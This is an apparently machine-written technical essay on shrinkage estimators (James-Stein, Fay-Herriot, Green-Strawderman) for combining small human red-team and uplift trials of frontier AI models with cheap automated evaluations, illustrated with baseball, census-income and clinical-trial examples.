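# Combining small human red-team trials with cheap automated evaluations: shrinkage estimation when the proxy's bias is unknown

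## Background: few human trials, many automated ones

Shrinkage estimation is a family of statistical methods for improving a noisy estimate by moving it part of the way toward a steadier value. These methods are useful when direct observations are scarce and related data are plentiful, as is now the case in the safety testing of AI models. Developers and governments want to know how often a person with access to a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) could complete a dangerous task, such as writing a workable laboratory protocol for a pathogen. Trials with people measure this most directly, but they are slow and often yield only a few dozen observations. Automated tests yield thousands of observations, but they measure something slightly different. An evaluator who has both kinds of data must decide whether to use the automated results to adjust the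 estimate from the human trials, and by how much.

### Testing with people

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a red team as a group of evaluators who search a system for vulnerabilities, limitations or openings for misuse. Red-teamers can change tactics as they learn how a model behaves, which a fixed list of questions does not allow. They mostly produce a list of failures. Finding none is weak evidence of safety, because a team with little time or access may have missed the problem. Red-teaming also tends to assess only the model's output. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that researchers recruit people to label outputs as harmful but rarely measure how much harm people could do with the model's help.

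Human uplift trials measure uplift, which here means how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Researchers assign participants at random to work with or without the model and compare how well the groups do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, describes the usual arrangement, in which the treatment group gets AI tools and the control group gets basic internet access. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that some organisations apply the word "uplift" to any gain in human performance and others only to help for bad actors, while OpenAI has used it for improvements between model versions.

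A dangerous-capability rate is the share of attempts at a dangerous task that succeed under stated conditions. When the outcome is success or failure, uplift is the difference between two such rates, so an estimate of uplift includes the noise in both estimated rates.

Most of these trials are small. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) compared eleven studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Four of the studies had 8 participants, 10 participants, 15 teams and 30 experts. Their own was the largest, with 527 red teams, but it covered four kinds of weapon with three groups each, or about 44 teams per group. Trials on other subjects can be bigger. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 uplift studies and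 found samples from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. But trials on harmless subjects can also be small. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a randomised study of whether AI agents help researchers reproduce published computational results, with 20 papers and 5 participants, all of them co-authors. The study found a statistically significant benefit but was too small to show whether the benefit held in every field.

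Human trials are few partly because they are expensive. The 2025 wet-lab trial of novices with and without AI help cost $1.9 million, ran for eight weeks and took the full attention of four people for over a year, according to an account published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Four new frontier models came out while the trial ran. The account's author, who worked on the trial, thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger constraint than a shortage of money.

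Suitable participants are also hard to recruit. Researchers cannot enlist real attackers, so they use students or professionals, whose motives differ. Specialists are expensive, and one expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had settled for law students because practising lawyers cost too much. A trial's results also apply to only one model, and researchers must find new participants to repeat it on the next. Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it may omit "high-effort" investigations such as uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment.

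### Automated evaluations

In an automated evaluation, software gives the model a set of questions or tasks, and a program or a second model scores the answers. A common result is the attack success rate, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define in *Comparison requires valid measurement* as the fraction of attacks that a human or machine judge counts as having elicited undesirable behaviour.

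Such tests can be very large. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a public benchmark of 520 prompts as a typical case and 100,000 trials as the feasible maximum. METR estimates that two leading biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million to build, about the same range as the wet-lab trial. Evaluators save money when they reuse a benchmark on later models, but they save less if models outgrow it within months.

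Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports both human and automated results for the same task. In one uplift trial, biologists with doctoral-level training wrote a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, ten had the older model Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview attempt the task alone five times. The twelve biologists assisted by Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18, and the model alone averaged 4.0. These averages are close, but with only twelve people and five runs, the true averages could still differ considerably.

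The company ran its automated tests on several snapshots of the model, saved at different points in training. Human trials took longer, so it ran them on one earlier snapshot. It then used the automated scores to argue that this snapshot was about as capable as the released model. The company was already using automated evidence to supplement its human trials, though by judgement rather than with a formula.

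An evaluator might plausibly have 20 human attempts at a task and 10,000 automated ones. The larger sample is not necessarily more trustworthy. Kaur lists three conditions that a test must meet before it supports claims about real use. It needs enough trials, its inputs must resemble those of deployment, and a good result must extend beyond the particular prompts in the test. Extra runs help only with the first. If a model's true harm rate on a test is 1%, 299 independent prompts are enough to keep the chance of seeing no harmful responses below 5%.

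But as Kaur points out, that 1% depends on the model and also on the attack method, the scoring rule, the threat model and how the testers sample. Changing any of these other factors changes the number even if the model stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues make a related distinction between reliability, which concerns sampling variation, and validity, which concerns systematic mismeasurement. Ten thousand runs reduce sampling variation, but they can still give a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

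Here the proxy is the automated result, and the proxy bias is the difference between what it measures on average and the true value. The true value is the rate that an unlimited number of human attempts would give under the trial's own conditions, so the human estimate is unbiased by definition. This definition is convenient, but it ignores faults in the trial itself, which shrinkage toward an automated result cannot correct. The volunteers are not terrorists, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that members of a control group may see AI-written text in ordinary search results or use a chatbot after hours. METR's account adds that participants may be slow to learn how to get the most from a model, so a trial can understate what practised users would achieve.

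### Bias, variance and mean squared error

If a study were repeated many times with fresh participants, its estimates would vary. The bias of an estimate is the difference between the average of these results and the truth. Its variance is the average squared distance of the results from their own average, and the standard error is the square root of the variance. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared distance of the results from the truth, and it equals the variance plus the squared bias. An estimate can therefore have a large MSE because it varies widely between repetitions or because it is consistently far from the truth.

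For a success rate p measured on n independent attempts, the variance is p(1 − p)/n. With a true rate of 5% and 20 attempts, that is 0.05 × 0.95 / 20 = 0.002375, or 23.75 in squared percentage points. The standard error is 4.9 points, about as large as the rate itself, so a repeat of the trial could easily give 0% or 10%. The standard error of an uplift estimate, the difference between two such groups, is 6.9 points. For 10,000 automated runs the standard error of the success rate is about 0.2 points if the runs are independent, which they would not be if they came from running 100 prompts 100 times each.

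Shrinkage adds some bias to an estimate but reduces its variance by more. One estimator dominates another if its expected error is never higher, whatever the true values are, and is lower for at least some of them. An estimator is admissible if no other estimator dominates it. An admissible estimator can still be a poor one. For example, the rule "always answer 5%" is admissible because no other rule can beat it when the true value is 5%.

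*Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2022) applies a classical result to this problem. For a single quantity and normally distributed data, the plain average is admissible, so no scheme for mixing in a proxy can beat it at every level of proxy bias. A method that is more accurate than the plain average when the proxy is good must therefore be less accurate at some other levels of bias, and it is useful to know which ones. (When an analyst estimates three or more quantities together and adds up their squared errors, shrinkage can dominate the separate averages, though not for any one quantity taken alone.)

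### The best weight when the size of the bias is known

The simplest combination is a weighted average. Let H be the human estimate, P the proxy and w the borrowing weight, the share of the distance from H to P that the combined estimate travels:

combined estimate = H + w(P − H) = (1 − w)H + wP

At w = 0 the evaluator ignores the proxy, and at w = 1 the proxy replaces the human trial. Write v for the variance of the human estimate and b for the proxy bias, and treat the proxy's own variance as negligible. The error of the combination is then (1 − w) times the error of the human estimate, plus w times b. Squaring this and averaging over repetitions removes the cross term, since the human error averages zero, and leaves

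MSE = (1 − w)²v + w²b²

A larger weight shrinks the first term and inflates the second. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives −2(1 − w)v + 2wb² = 0, and so

best w = v / (v + b²)

Oberst and colleagues give a general version that allows for noise in the proxy and correlation between the two estimates; it reduces to this one when both are absent. At the best weight w, the MSE is (1 − w)v, which is lower than the MSE of the human trial alone by a fraction w.

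Because b is squared, only the size of the bias matters, not its direction. An evaluator who knew both would subtract the bias from the proxy and hardly need the human trial. Squaring also treats a proxy that reads 2 points too low as no worse than one that reads 2 points too high, which is questionable when measuring a danger.

For the trial of 20 attempts at a true rate of 5%, v is 23.75. If the evaluator knows that the proxy bias is 2 points, the best weight is 23.75 / (23.75 + 4) = 0.86, and MSE falls by 86%. If the known bias is 10 points, the best weight is 23.75 / (23.75 + 100) = 0.19, and MSE falls by 19%. The table compares the best weight with a fixed half-and-half average.

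| Size of proxy bias | Best weight | MSE at best weight, against human trial alone | MSE at a fixed weight of 0.5, against human trial alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.86 | 86% lower | 71% lower |
| 5 points | 0.49 | 49% lower | 49% lower |
| 10 points | 0.19 | 19% lower | 30% higher |
| 20 points | 0.06 | 6% lower | about 4.5 times as high |

With the right weight, even a poor proxy helps a little. A fixed weight w brings the MSE below v only if the squared bias is smaller than v(2 − w)/w. For the half-and-half average, the bias must be below √3 standard errors, or about 8.4 points. Discarding the human trial and reporting only the proxy lowers the MSE only if the bias is below one standard error, 4.9 points. A cautious weight of 0.1 helps until the bias reaches about 21 points, but it can never reduce MSE by more than 19%.

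Underestimating the bias does more harm than overestimating it. Suppose the evaluator believes the bias is 2 points and sets the weight at 0.86, but the bias is really 10 points. The MSE is then about three times that of the human trial alone. If the evaluator instead believes the bias is 10 points and it is really 2, the weight of 0.19 still cuts MSE by 34%, though the correct weight would cut it by 86%.

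In practice the evaluator does not know b, and the main evidence about it is the same small human sample that the proxy was meant to supplement. The obvious estimate of the bias is the gap between the automated result and the human one. As Oberst and colleagues observe, when the two results are independent, the variance of that gap is the sum of their variances, so the bias is at least as hard to estimate as the rate. In the example, the gap has a standard error of 4.9 points, so a proxy that is off by 2 points can easily produce the same gap as one that is off by 10.

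## Batting averages and small-town incomes: how shrinkage came to be used

An evaluator with one human estimate and one proxy can judge the proxy's bias only from the gap between them. When an analyst estimates many quantities at once, each with its own target value to shrink toward, any one gap between estimate and target is mostly noise, but the average size of the gaps shows how far off the targets typically are. Statisticians came to this idea through a problem in pure theory and took about twenty years to apply it.

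### The James-Stein estimator

The usual way to estimate several unrelated means is to average the observations on each one separately. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, proved that for three or more means another estimator dominates this one. He assumed independent, normally distributed data with equal, known variances, and measured error by the sum of the squared errors over all the means. For one or two means, no estimator dominates the separate averages. In 1961 James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave a simple formula for a dominating estimator.

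Let H₁ to Hₖ be direct estimates of k quantities, each with variance v, and let P₁ to Pₖ be targets that the analyst fixes without looking at the data. The James-Stein estimator moves every direct estimate the same share of the way to its target:

estimate of quantity i = Hᵢ + w(Pᵢ − Hᵢ)

w = (k − 2)v / S, where S = (H₁ − P₁)² + … + (Hₖ − Pₖ)²

The borrowing weight w depends on S, the sum of the squared gaps between the direct estimates and their targets. The estimates barely move when S is large. If S is very small, the formula can give a weight above 1, which would move the estimates past their targets. Capping the weight at 1 prevents this and lowers the expected total error further.

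The guarantee holds even if the targets are poor guesses. The targets can also be the results of an earlier experiment. Stein considered this case in 1956 and found that, with many quantities, shrinking toward the earlier results is nearly as good as averaging the two experiments with the ideal weights, even if nobody knows how noisy the earlier one was. But he assumed that the earlier experiment was unbiased, and the problem is harder when one of the two measurements is biased.

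### Why it works

Random error makes a set of estimates more spread out than the true values. On average, S exceeds the sum of squared distances between the true values and the targets by kv, so moving the estimates toward the targets removes some of the excess.

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, derive the exact formula by treating the true values as draws from a distribution. Suppose the targets' biases are normally distributed around zero with variance A. If the analyst knew A, the best weight would be v/(v + A), which is the formula for a single proxy with A in place of the squared bias b². The analyst doesn't know A but can learn about it from the gaps. Each gap combines a sampling error of variance v with a bias of variance A, so its variance is v + A. S is therefore (v + A) times a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom,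 which is the sum of k squared standard normal values. The reciprocal of such a variable averages 1/(k − 2) if k is at least 3, so the James-Stein weight, (k − 2)v/S, averages exactly v/(v + A) and is an unbiased estimate of the best weight.

Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes because the analyst estimates the prior distribution from the data instead of assuming it. Having to estimate A loses a fraction 2/k of the reduction in MSE that an analyst who knew A would achieve. The estimator therefore achieves a third of that reduction with three quantities and 80% of it with ten.

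The guarantee itself does not depend on any distribution of biases. One proof uses the unbiased estimate of risk, which Stein (1981), in *Estimation of the Mean of a Multivariate Normal Distribution*, worked out for estimators in general. Risk here means expected total squared error. Take v = 1, measure everything from the targets so that each Pᵢ is 0, and shrink each estimate by a share c/S, where c is a constant still to choose. If θᵢ is the true value, the total squared error is

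Σ(Hᵢ − θᵢ)² − 2c Σ(Hᵢ − θᵢ)Hᵢ/S + c²/S

The first term averages k, which is the error of the direct estimates. The middle term contains the unknown θᵢ, but integration by parts removes it. For a normal variable with variance 1, the average of (Hᵢ − θᵢ) times a function of the data equals the average of that function's derivative with respect to Hᵢ. The derivative of Hᵢ/S is 1/S − 2Hᵢ²/S², and these derivatives add up to (k − 2)/S. The risk is therefore the average of

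k − [2c(k − 2) − c²]/S

The bracket is largest at c = k − 2, where the expression becomes k − (k − 2)²/S. This is below k for every data set, so its average is below k whatever the true values are. With two quantities, the bracket reduces to −c², which is never positive, so this kind of shrinkage cannot help.

The size of the gain depends on how accurate the targets are. For ten quantities, Efron and Morris's upper bound on the risk implies that the estimator cuts total error by 80% if the targets are exactly right. If each target is off by one standard error of the direct estimates, the cut is at least 36%. At two standard errors it is at least 13%, and at five at least 2%. A fixed half-and-half average of the target and the direct estimate would do better at one standard error, but at five its total error would be 6.5 times that of the direct estimates.

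An analyst can estimate the gain without knowing the true values, because the expression for risk contains only the data. Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, do this for ten New York hospitals, using a 1992 index of success in heart bypass surgery. They scale the index so that the state average is 0 and each hospital's standard error is 1. The squared gaps from the state average sum to 11.62, so the weight on that average is 8/11.62 = 0.69, and the best hospital's score falls from 2.05 to 0.64. The estimated total error is 4.5, against 10 for the unshrunken scores.

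### Eighteen batters

By 1975 few practitioners had adopted the method. Efron and Morris listed several reasons, including distrust of total squared error as a measure and a feeling that the gains could not be worth the trouble. The statistician J. W. Tukey had told a 1972 meeting that the savings in practice would not exceed ten percent. Efron and Morris answered with examples in which they could later check the estimates against the true values.

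The best-known example concerns batting averages, the share of a baseball player's official turns at bat that end in a hit. Efron and Morris took 18 major-league players who each had 45 at-bats at the start of the 1970 season and tried to predict each player's average over the rest of it. They chose Roberto Clemente because he was an exceptionally good hitter and would be a hard case for shrinkage. The other 17 were all the players the *New York Times* listed with 45 at-bats on either of two dates.

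The variance of a success rate depends on the rate, so they first transformed the averages to a scale on which each has a variance close to 1. They used the mean of the 18 players as the target. Because this target comes from the same data, the formula uses k − 3 in place of k − 2, and the guarantee holds only for four or more quantities. The weight on the group mean was 0.79, so each player's estimate moved about four-fifths of the way to that mean.

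The raw averages had a total squared error of 17.56, and the James-Stein estimates had 5.01, which is 71% less. The James-Stein estimate was closer to the truth for 15 of the 18 players.

Much of this gain arose because 45 at-bats reveal little about a batter. Predicting the group mean for every player would have given a total error of about 5.7 on the same data, nearly as good as the James-Stein result. The players were similar, and the estimator's merit was that it estimated this similarity from the data. The "true" averages used to measure error were also imperfect, since one player batted only 70 more times that season. Efron and Morris note that this noise adds equally to every method's error, which makes the relative advantage of shrinkage look smaller than it is.

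### Total error and individual error

Estimates became worse for three players: Clemente, Swoboda and Rodriguez. The table gives their figures and those of three others. Its last column gives the estimates from a capped version of the estimator.

| Player | First 45 at-bats | Rest of season | James-Stein | James-Stein with a cap of 0.68 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .346 | .290 | .351 |
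| F. Robinson | .378 | .298 | .286 | .329 |
| Swoboda | .244 | .230 | .259 | .259 |
| Rodriguez | .222 | .226 | .254 | .254 |
| Munson | .178 | .316 | .244 | .218 |
| Alvis | .156 | .200 | .239 | .194 |

Swoboda and Rodriguez were below-average hitters whose early records happened to be about right, so shrinkage made their estimates too high. Clemente's early record overstated his ability, so some shrinkage was appropriate, but the formula lowered his estimate too far, as if he were an average player on a lucky run.

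Such failures are consistent with the theory. Since a single direct estimate is admissible, the guarantee can cover only the total error. In the worst case, which Stein described in 1956, all the true values but one equal their targets, and the remaining one is far from its target. The many good targets keep the weight on the targets high, so the outlier's estimate is pulled too far toward its own. With k quantities, the expected squared error for the outlier can reach about k/4 times that of its direct estimate, even while the total falls by half. For the 18 batters, Efron and Morris put the maximum at 4.60 times.

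In a set of danger estimates, the outlier might be the one harm type where a model is unusually capable. A lower total error is little help to an evaluator who cares most about that category. Morris and Lysy raise the same objection about hospitals, whose administrators might not agree that an error at a children's hospital can offset an error elsewhere. An analyst can weight the categories unequally and find a shrinkage estimator that dominates for those weights, but it generally won't dominate for others. Only the separate direct estimates are safe under every set of weights.

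The guarantee also holds for unrelated quantities. In *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, Vassend, Sober and Fitelson discuss an example in which the analyst adds the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the 18 batting averages. Shrinking all 19 numbers toward their common mean still lowers the expected total error. But the answer depends on how the analyst states the problem. If 40% of the sampled cars are foreign, the estimate moves down toward the common mean of about 27%. If the analyst instead records the 60% that are domestic, that figure also moves down, and the two estimates no longer add up to 100%. The contradiction disappears when the analyst shrinks each quantity toward its own target, because a target of 30% for foreign cars is also a target of 70% for domestic ones.

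### Capping the movement of each estimate

In an earlier paper, Efron and Morris had proposed a compromise they called limited translation. The analyst computes the James-Stein estimate but caps its distance from the direct estimate at a set number of standard errors.

In one version for the baseball data, the limit was 0.68 standard errors. This cut the maximum expected squared error for any one player from 4.60 to 1.52 times that of the direct estimate, and kept 80% of the expected saving in total error. The limit affected only the top four and bottom three batters. Clemente's estimate became .351, close to his actual .346.

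The total error with this cap was 5.8, somewhat worse than without one. A looser cap gave about 4.5, which was better than no cap. Both caps increased the largest single error, which was for Munson, who hit .178 in his first 45 at-bats and .316 afterwards. Full shrinkage would have brought his estimate closer to .316, but the tighter cap stopped it at .218. A cap protects categories that really are unusual at the expense of those that only look unusual, and the direct data alone are not enough to tell which is which.

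Other information can sometimes show who needs this protection. Efron and Morris expected the cap to help Clemente because they knew how well he had hit in earlier years. If they had used those years to set his target, his estimate would have needed less protection. The US Census Bureau did this for small towns, using administrative records to give each town its own target.

### Incomes of small places

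In the 1970s the US Census Bureau supplied the Treasury with income estimates for about 39,500 local governments in a revenue-sharing programme. The estimates started from the 1970 census, which collected income from a 20% sample. Robert Fay, then at the Bureau, describes the problem in a chapter of *Synthetic Estimates for Small Areas* (1979), the papers of a National Institute on Drug Abuse workshop. For a place of 100 people, the standard error of income per head was about 30% of the estimate. The Bureau considered this too noisy, so for the roughly 15,000 places with fewer than 500 people, it discarded the local sample and used the average for the surrounding county.

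That policy amounted to a borrowing weight of 1. Yet many places differed from their counties by far more than sampling error could explain. Fay and Herriot, in a paper of 1979, replaced the policy with a weighted combination. Their model has two levels:

survey figure for place i = true value for place i + sampling error, with variance Dᵢ

true value for place i = regression prediction for place i + misfit, with variance A

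The survey figure is the logarithm of income per head, so that errors are proportional. The regression predicts it from auxiliary records. As *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012) recounts, these were the county's income per head, tax-return data and housing data from the census. Fay and Herriot fitted separate regressions for each state, and within each state for places under 500 people and places of 500 to 999. The combined estimate is

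[A / (A + Dᵢ)] × survey figure + [Dᵢ / (A + Dᵢ)] × regression prediction

The weight on the survey figure is A/(A + Dᵢ), where A is the between-place variance and Dᵢ is the sampling variance. The borrowing weight is the remainder, Dᵢ/(A + Dᵢ), so places with noisier survey figures borrow more. The James-Stein formula uses the same borrowing weight for every estimate because it assumes that all the direct estimates are equally noisy.

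Efron and Morris applied the same kind of weight to the prevalence of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest measured rate was 29.3% above the expected level, but it had few observations, so its estimate shrank to 3.5% above. The next city had a much larger sample and fell only from 21.4% to 19.2% above, which put it first.

Morris and Lysy show that when the variances are very unequal, an estimator can dominate the direct estimates for all possible true values only if it shrinks the noisier figures *less*. Users of the Fay-Herriot model want to shrink those figures more, so they give up the unconditional guarantee and assume that the misfits share a common distribution. If that assumption holds, shrinkage can reduce the expected error for each place and not just the total, where each place's error is averaged over the misfits it might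 have had.

The size of A varied widely between states. A value of 0.04 corresponds to a typical misfit of about 20%. In a state with that value, the survey figure and the regression estimate would get equal weight for a place of 225 people, where the survey figure also had a standard error of about 20%. The borrowing weight would be 0.69 for a place of 100 people and 0.36 for one of 400. Better records lowered A and so increased borrowing. For places under 500 people in Illinois, A was 0.036 when the regression used only county income and 0.017 when it also used tax and housing data. In North Dakota, the same additions lowered A from 0.072 to 0.004.

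Fay and Herriot also adopted limited translation. They did not let any combined estimate lie more than one standard error from the survey figure.

### Checking the income estimates

In 1973 the Bureau took special censuses in a random sample of places and asked every resident about income in 1972. Twenty-four of these places had fewer than 1,000 people in 1970. Fay compared the results with three estimates of 1972 income, each made by applying the same updating factor to a different 1970 figure. The table gives each estimate's average percentage difference from the special census, ignoring sign.

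| Population in 1970 | Places checked | Local sample alone | County figure | Fay-Herriot estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 17 | 28.6% | 31.6% | 22.0% |
| 500 to 999 | 7 | 19.1% | 19.3% | 15.6% |

The combined estimate was more accurate in each group than either of the two estimates that went into it. Neither of those two was clearly better than the other, which is when a weighted average helps most. For Bryant Township in South Dakota, the local sample gave an income of $1,120 per person, the combined estimate was $2,158, and the special census figure was $2,412.

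Shrinkage again improved the estimates only on average. The combined estimate was more accurate than the local sample for 15 of the 24 places and less accurate for 9. In Benton, New Hampshire, the sample figure was 61% too high. The county figure was even higher, so shrinkage raised the error to 79%.

With only 24 places, this is modest evidence. All three estimates also share any error from the updating factor, and Fay thought the special census figures were probably too low because the Bureau had not filled in missing answers. He therefore ran a second, larger check. He sorted places by taxable income and grouped them in tens, which made the sample figure for each group much more accurate than the figure for a single place. The combined estimates came within 10% of the group's sample figure in 81% of 212 groups, compared with 52% for the county averages. This shows that the combined estimates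 preserved real differences between places that the county averages had erased. The check is a weaker test of accuracy, because the combined estimates include the same sample data that Fay compared them with.

The Bureau used the new estimates from income year 1974 onward. The model has since become a standard tool of small-area estimation, the branch of survey statistics that makes estimates for many categories with few observations in each. *Mean Squared Prediction Error Estimators of EBLUP of a Small Area Mean* (2024) attributes the model's popularity partly to its simplicity and its ability to protect the confidentiality of individual records. Researchers have recently begun to apply it to AI systems.

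### How the misfit stands in for proxy bias

The regression prediction is a proxy for a town's income that has almost no sampling noise compared with the survey figure but is wrong by an unknown amount in each town. The Fay-Herriot borrowing weight therefore has the same form as the best weight on a single proxy, with the average squared misfit in place of the squared bias.

The regression first removes any bias that the places have in common. If every small town earned 10% less than its county, the regression would estimate this gap from the survey figures and correct for it. Only the bias that varies irregularly from town to town remains in A. A proxy can therefore be far too high or too low and still be useful, if its error is similar everywhere or can be predicted from the auxiliary records.

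To estimate A, Fay and Herriot compare the gaps between survey and regression with the gaps that sampling error alone would produce. They look for the value of A that satisfies

Σ (survey figure − regression prediction)² / (A + Dᵢ) = n − p

n is the number of places and p the number of coefficients in the regression. If A is right, each squared gap averages about A + Dᵢ, its variance, so each term contributes about 1, minus an adjustment for fitting p coefficients. A is positive if the gaps are too large for sampling error to explain. Otherwise the equation has no positive solution and A is set to 0. The regression and A depend on each other, so the calculation alternates between them until both stop changing.

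This works better with more categories. With k categories of equal variance and normal errors, the average squared gap has a relative standard error of about √(2/k), which is 45% for ten categories and 10% for 200. In the earlier example, 20 human attempts at a true rate of 5% had a variance of 23.75 squared points. If the proxy is typically off by 2 points, the average squared gap should be about 28, and if it is off by 10 points, about 124. Ten such categories would usually be enough to distinguish these cases, but one would not. Ten would not reliably distinguish 2 points from 5, since the expected average squared gap at 5 points is only about 49.

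Two more examples in Fay's chapter, both about the proportion of children living in poverty in each US state, show where the method can go wrong. In the first, the direct estimates came from a monthly national survey, and their sampling errors were too large for the Bureau to estimate the regression's misfit from the gaps between the survey and the regression. The Bureau instead tested a similar regression on the change from 1960 to 1970, when censuses supplied the true values, and used the errors from that test as an allowance for bias. With that allowance, the survey figure received a weight above 0.2 in only two states, New York and California. Such an allowance is valid only while the relationship behind the regression stays the same, and Fay lists changes in that relationship as a separate source of error.

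The second example used a larger survey from 1976, with sampling errors of about 10%. The survey and the regression differed by 14% on average. Subtracting the squares gives 14² − 10² = 96, so the regression's misfit appeared to be about 10%. But when the Bureau reinterviewed some households more carefully, it found that the survey also had errors of roughly 7% that were unrelated to sample size. The regression's misfit was then perhaps 7%. The first calculation had counted these errors in the direct measurement (the survey) as errors in the proxy (the regression), so the resulting weights would have favoured the survey too much.

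The Fay-Herriot model also treats the sampling variances Dᵢ as known. In practice, as *Simulation-based Calibration of Uncertainty Intervals under Approximate Bayesian Estimation* (2024) explains, they are noisy estimates, which statisticians usually smooth across categories before fitting the model. Errors in them carry over to A, because A is the part of the gaps that the sampling variances don't explain. A single value of A also describes only the typical category. A town whose income the records predict unusually badly gets the same A as its neighbours, so only the one-standard-error cap protects its estimate from being shrunk too far.

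## Clinical trials and observational records: shrinking toward an estimate of unknown bias

Medical researchers have long faced a similar problem. A randomised trial gives an unbiased estimate of a treatment's effect, but it often has few patients in each subgroup. Observational records, such as health data on people who chose the treatment, cover many more patients. But people who chose it may differ from people who didn't in ways that nobody recorded. Statisticians call this unmeasured confounding, and it biases the comparison by an unknown amount. The trial corresponds to the human estimate, the observational record to the proxy, and each patient subgroup to a category.

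The Census Bureau could accept a method that worked on average over thousands of towns. A researcher with six subgroups has more reason to want a guarantee that the observational data, however biased, won't make the estimates worse.

### A guarantee for any bias

Green and Strawderman gave such a guarantee in 1991, in *A James-Stein Type Estimator for Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*. Each of k categories has two measurements. The trial result Hᵢ averages the true value. The proxy result Pᵢ averages the true value plus a bias bᵢ, which is unknown and can differ between categories. The combined estimate is

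Hᵢ + w(Pᵢ − Hᵢ), where w = (k − 2)v / S, capped at 1

*A Semi-Parametric Basis for Combining Estimation Problems Under Quadratic Loss* (Judge and Mittelhammer, 2003) lists the assumptions under which the combined estimate dominates the trial results in total squared error, whatever the biases are. The two sets of results must be independent and normally distributed, every category within a set must have the same known variance, and there must be at least three categories.

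The formula is the James-Stein estimator with the proxy results as targets. The James-Stein guarantee requires targets fixed in advance, but proxy results are random. In *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators*, Rosenman, Basse and colleagues (2020) therefore treat the proxy results as fixed at their observed values. Because the trial is independent of the proxy, this doesn't change the distribution of the trial's errors, so the guarantee holds for those targets. Since it holds for every possible set of proxy results, it also holds on average over them. The argument assumes nothing about the distribution of the proxy's errors, but it does require the trial's errors to be normal, which is doubtful for a handful of pass-or-fail attempts.

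The formula applies when the errors in the two sets are independent. If one lenient grader scores both the human and the automated attempts, both results will be too high, and moving one toward the other will remove less error than the formula implies. Judge and Mittelhammer derive the best weight for this case, which is the difference between the trial's total variance and the total covariance between the two sets, divided by the average value of S.

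If the results are independent, the expected value of S is kv plus the proxy's total variance plus the sum of the squared biases. The analyst doesn't have to separate the last two terms, because noise and bias in the proxy both widen the gaps and lower the proxy's weight.

### Why the error stays bounded

A simpler way to combine two measurements is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, which ignores bias. With 20 human attempts and 10,000 automated ones at similar success rates, this precision-weighted average gives the proxy a weight of 0.998, so the human trial barely affects the estimate. Pooling all the attempts into one data set has the same effect. The mean squared error of the average grows with the square of the bias, without limit.

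Green and Strawderman's weight falls as the gaps widen. If every gap doubles, S quadruples and the weight drops to a quarter, so each estimate moves half as far. As with the James-Stein estimator, the expected saving in total error is (k − 2)²v² times the average of 1/S, or more with the cap. As the biases grow, the saving approaches zero but never becomes a loss, and the combined estimate approaches the trial result.

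The table compares the two methods for six categories whose trial results each have a standard error of 10 points, assuming the proxy's sampling noise is negligible. The last column uses Efron and Morris's upper bound on James-Stein risk.

| Typical proxy bias (root mean square) | Total error of pooled data, relative to trial alone | Total error of Green-Strawderman estimate, relative to trial alone |
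|---|---|---|
| 0 points | close to 0 | at most 0.33 |
| 5 points | 0.25 | at most 0.52 |
| 10 points | 1.0 | at most 0.73 |
| 20 points | 4.0 | at most 0.90 |
| 50 points | 25 | at most 0.98 |

An evaluator who knew that the bias was under 5 points should pool the data. Without that knowledge, the evaluator gives up some of the gain from pooling to protect against a bad proxy. Little gain remains once the proxy is typically off by two standard errors of the trial.

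### Even and uneven bias

For the same six categories, v is 100 and (k − 2)v is 400. If every trial result differs from its proxy by 15 points, S is 6 × 225 = 1,350, the borrowing weight is 400/1,350 = 0.30, and each estimate moves 4.4 points toward its proxy. The total squared error is then 481 by Stein's unbiased estimate of risk, 20% less than the 600 for the trial alone.

Now suppose that one category differs by 60 points and the other five by 5 points each. S is 3,725 and the weight for all six falls to 0.11, so the five categories where the proxy looks good move only about half a point each. Without the sixth category, they would have moved the full 5 points, because their gaps are smaller than sampling noise usually produces.

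Shrinkage can also worsen the estimate for the outlying category, which still moves 6.4 points toward a proxy that is almost certainly wrong about that category. By Stein's estimate, applied to each category separately, the outlier's expected squared error rises from 100 to about 162, while each other category's falls to about 79. The total across categories is still 7% lower than without shrinkage.

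A less extreme outlier fares worse. The next table keeps five gaps at 5 points and varies the sixth.

| Gap in the sixth category | Borrowing weight | Movement of the sixth | Movement of each other category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 1.00 | 15.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 20 points | 0.76 | 15.2 points | 3.8 points |
| 30 points | 0.39 | 11.7 points | 2.0 points |
| 60 points | 0.11 | 6.4 points | 0.5 points |
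| 100 points | 0.04 | 4.0 points | 0.2 points |

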